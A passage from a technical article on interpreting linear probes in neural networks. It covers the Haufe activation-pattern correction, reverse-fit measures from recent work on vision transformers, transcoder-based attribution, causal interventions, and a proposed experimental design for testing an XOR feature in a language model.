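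Neuroscientists often face this problem when they decode brain recordings. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* calls it "severely misleading" to interpret a decoder's raw weights biologically. *Envelope reconstruction of speech and music highlights stronger tracking of speech* warns that weights may cancel irrelevant structure in the recordings instead of reflecting a neural response.

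Both papers use versions of a correction that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014. If p is the list of the probe's weights and Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correction, as *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives it, is

pattern = Σₓp

If e has a variance of 4 in the example, x₁ and x₂ have variances of 5 and 4 and a covariance of 4. The pattern is (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), which correctly assigns the whole signal to x₁. Each entry is the covariance between a coordinate and the probe's output, so an inaccurate probe gives an inaccurate correction.

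For an XOR, researchers can compute the interaction vector w directly from the average activations for the four combinations of the two input values, without training a probe. They should therefore rank features by their interaction coefficients and use a probe's weights only to see how the probe combines those features.

The difference between weights and signal also matters when researchers delete a direction. If they delete the probe's direction in the example, both coordinates become y/2 + e. The original probe then outputs zero for every sentence, but a retrained probe still gets about 60% right if the noise is normal. If they delete the pattern's direction instead, only e remains and accuracy falls to 50%. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the general point that deleting a single direction does not test necessity.

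Deleting w is a stronger intervention, because it puts the four average activations in one plane. But under all three views this should ruin the XOR probe, since w is the interaction wherever it came from. The deletion is therefore a useful test only when researchers also look at what the model does.

### How much of the activation a feature explains

An ordinary probe predicts a feature from the activation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that researchers should also predict the activation from the feature. The paper starts from a theorem that a linear probe on enough random nonlinear features can approximate any target in a broad class of smooth functions, so high accuracy may show only that the network is wide.

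They propose three additional measures:

- *Reverse fit* is the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the chosen factors can predict. Its maximum depends on how the variance is distributed, so the paper also reports the reverse fit as a fraction of this ceiling.
- *Spectral concentration* measures how far the activations' leading directions are linear functions of the factors.
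- *Transfer* measures whether a probe trained under one condition works under another.

A simulation shows why these measures add information. Kutluozen and colleagues drew two numbers at random, passed them through 256 fixed cosine functions, and fed the results into a small ReLU network. Some networks kept their random weights. Others learned to report the two numbers through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These are the results for networks 1,024 units wide, where a fit of 1 is perfect:

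| Network | Forward fit | Reverse fit |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.784 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.994 |

The forward fit of the random networks was close to 1 by a width of about 100, so an ordinary probe can't distinguish a network that learned to output the numbers from one that learned nothing. In the network trained with weight decay, two directions carried 99.6% of the variance, compared with about 25% in the random network. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps because reading a number from a weak direction requires large readout weights.

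The other two measures, spectral concentration and transfer score, were less reliable at this width. Even random networks reached a spectral concentration of 0.71, and their transfer scores were close to those of trained networks.

#### Results on vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues applied the measures to six pretrained vision transformers. Their main test used cartoon scenes of four people and two animals, drawn in an underwater style and a western style, with the positions of the figures as the factors. For one model, DINOv3-B/16, the results were:

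| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward fit, tuned probe | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse fit | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse fit as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Another test, using a different summary of the model's activations, trained a probe on one style and had it predict positions in the other. Its correlation with the true positions averaged 0.65 for the pretrained model and 0.23 for the random one. Within a single style, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.51. Pretraining therefore raised the correlation about as much across styles as within them.

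All six transformers had a higher reverse fit on these scenes than the same models with random weights. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, the two pretrained models tested reached 28 to 36% of the ceiling, compared with 7 to 11% for random weights. But the factors never dominated the activations. In larger DINOv3 models, positions could be decoded better but accounted for a smaller share of the variance.

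An untrained network can also score high. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, a randomly initialized DINOv3-B/16 had a reverse fit of 0.61, while the pretrained version had 0.09. The position and size of a single shape account for much of the variation in such images, so a network that hardly transforms its input can score well. Raw pixels scored 0.84 on a similar dataset.

#### What the measures would show about XOR

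Kutluozen and colleagues leave language models to future work, but the reverse fit for an XOR is easy to define. If the four combinations are equally common, it is the squared length of w divided by the total variance of the activations. Under both accidental views, this value should be small. A large value would count against them, unless a network with shuffled weights also produces one.

A low score shows only that a feature doesn't dominate the activations, not whether the model computed it. If a model stores an XOR perfectly along one of 100 directions with equal variance, the forward fit is perfect but the reverse fit is only 1%. The weak but fully used XOR in Lampinen and colleagues' networks is a real example. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures underweight features that are sparse, weak or in superposition, and give low scores to factors that a model represents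 faithfully along a curve.

### Tracing the probe's signal back through the model

The aggregation and mixing views differ mainly over which parts of the model produce the interaction, so a direct approach is to look for those parts. Palit and colleagues developed Concept-Targeted Attribution to do this. It replaces the model's MLPs, which do most of the nonlinear processing within each layer, with a transcoder. This second network approximates the MLPs' output as a sum of sparse features. The method then traces how these features contribute to the probe's score. Earlier methods instead traced contributions to the model's preference for a particular next word.

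Palit and colleagues found that some influential features had little to do with the concept being probed. For sentiment in film reviews, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases and fired almost equally on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detected that the text was a review. For truthfulness, an important feature fired on the names of cities and countries. The probes also relied consistently on some of the same features, since the most predictive ones appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

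An XOR probe needs an extra step, because a feature can add a lot to the score without helping to distinguish the XOR. Since the probe's score is a sum of contributions, the interaction coefficients of the contributions add up to that of the score. A made-up example shows the calculation:

| Source of the contribution | Alice and "not" | Alice only | "not" only | Neither | Interaction coefficient |
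|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text is dialogue | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| The speaker is Alice | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice is contradicting someone | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total score | 8.3 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

The two largest contributions supply none of the interaction, and a small one supplies two thirds of it. The aggregation view predicts that features we can name, like the small one, will account for most of the total. The mixing view predicts many small contributions with no common theme. If the model computes the XOR for a purpose, a few parts should supply most of it.

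The method can miss sources too. Palit and colleagues note that a feature the transcoder omits or merges with another can't appear in the results. The transcoder also replaces only the MLPs, so interference in attention, which Hoagy proposed, might be counted under "everything else". A name like "Alice is contradicting someone" is a researcher's interpretation of the texts that activate a feature. Palit and colleagues traced probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, but didn't trace any for XOR.

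### Changing the XOR and watching the model

Researchers can run a causal test of whether the model's behaviour depends on the interaction. For a sentence with product ab, they subtract 2ab·w from the activation, which reverses the average interaction and leaves the average effects of a and b unchanged. They then run the rest of the model on the altered activation and compare its next-word probabilities with the originals. As a control, they should also shift the activation by the same distance in random directions, since any large enough change will affect the output.

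The model may represent the XOR differently from the average w, so some researchers search for the best subspace to change. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) describes a protocol that combines linear probes with such a search. The search learns a rotation of the activations that gives each intermediate quantity its own block of coordinates, while the network's weights stay fixed. For each quantity, the protocol uses 10,000 pairs of inputs to learn the rotation, 1,000 to validate it and 2,000 to test it. Separate test pairs are needed because a flexible search could fit accidents of the training pairs.

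If reversing the XOR has no effect, later layers probably don't use it in the texts tested. They might use it in other texts, or use a second copy stored elsewhere. Even if later layers never used the XOR, that would not show that the probe assembled it. If early layers compute many combinations in advance, most of them would have no effect on any given text. Likewise, Palit and colleagues deleted features specific to the toxicity probe without changing the next word, but this does not show that the model failed to detect the toxicity.

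A change in the output when activations are moved along w doesn't prove that the model computes the XOR either. If w is a sum of many useful features, moving along it changes all of them, and the output may change for reasons unrelated to the XOR. The effect has to be specific to the XOR. For truth and negation, the model should reverse its judgement of a statement. For *has_alice XOR has_not*, it is hard to say what the effect should be, because nobody knows what the model would use this XOR for.

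Hänni and colleagues distinguish features that a linear probe can only separate from features whose value it can read with a small error on every input. This distinction offers a way to assess whether later layers could use an XOR, because later neurons can combine features of the second kind in further ANDs and ORs but generally cannot do so with the first. A centred XOR probe with normal noise and 99% accuracy typically misses its target values of +1 and −1 by 0.43, so its output is a poor input for further computation. A much smaller error would make it more plausible that later layers use the XOR.

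To test whether the model computes a feature, researchers have to look at what happens before the activation. They can measure how much each attention head and MLP adds to w and then disable the largest contributors. If one part supplies most of w, and disabling it makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text in which the XOR matters, computation is the best explanation. Hoagy suggested also probing for XORs in a small network trained on a task that gives it no reason to learn them, and in a network with hand-constructed weights, which rules out any learned XOR.

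### A combined test for *has_alice XOR has_not*

A good experiment on Marks's original example could start with a better dataset. He gave each statement and its negation the same name. If every statement instead appears in all four versions, with Alice or Bob and with or without "not", it provides its own estimate of the interaction:

wᵢ = ¼ [h(Alice, not) + h(Bob, plain) − h(Alice, plain) − h(Bob, not)]

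Here h is the activation at the final full stop. The subtraction cancels everything that depends only on the statement (such as the city), the name or "not". Marks's 1,496 statements would produce 5,984 texts, half of which he already has.

Adding "not" also changes whether a statement is true, so within a single statement the interaction between name and truth looks the same as the one between name and negation. The name-truth interaction has the opposite sign for statements that start out false, so it cancels on average if half of the statements without "not" are true. All texts about the same city should go into the same set, either training or test, to remove the dependence that affected Marks's split.

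Researchers would first confirm that the probe beats 50% on centred data and that control probes don't. They would then build the same four versions from product reviews, legal documents and random text, and carry out the following tests:

| Test | Correlated features | Nonlinear mixing | Computation for later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the city probe to other texts | fails where the features change | fails where the surrounding text changes the mixing | works |
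| Balance or reverse suspected features | accuracy falls | little change | little change |
| Compare w across many pairs of features | larger where many features respond to both | roughly follows the product of the two strengths | larger for useful pairs |
| Trace w to its sources | many features with recognisable meanings | many small sources with no common theme | a few parts supply most of it |
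| Reverse the interaction | weak or scattered effects | weak or scattered effects | a specific change in predictions |

These predictions are inferences from the three views, and no single test is decisive. If a probe fails on legal documents but works after retraining, that would count against an XOR stored for general use. Researchers would then need balancing and tracing to distinguish between the two accidental explanations. If the probe works everywhere but reversing the interaction has no effect, the model may compute the XOR in advance without using it. The strongest evidence for purposeful computation would be a probe that transfers, a small group of components that supplies w, and a specific effect on the output.

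Researchers have completed only the early parts of this design. Marks balanced the four combinations, tested on held-out statements, centred the data, ran the shuffled-weights control and plotted the leading directions. No one appears to have published results for this XOR from transfer tests, random-label controls, balanced or reversed features, removal followed by retraining, reverse fit, tracing or causal intervention.

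Transfer is the easiest missing test to run, because it requires only new texts and an existing probe. Tracing requires a transcoder for the model. Palit and colleagues worked with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, so researchers using the same tools would first have to show that *has_alice XOR has_not* is readable in one of those smaller models.
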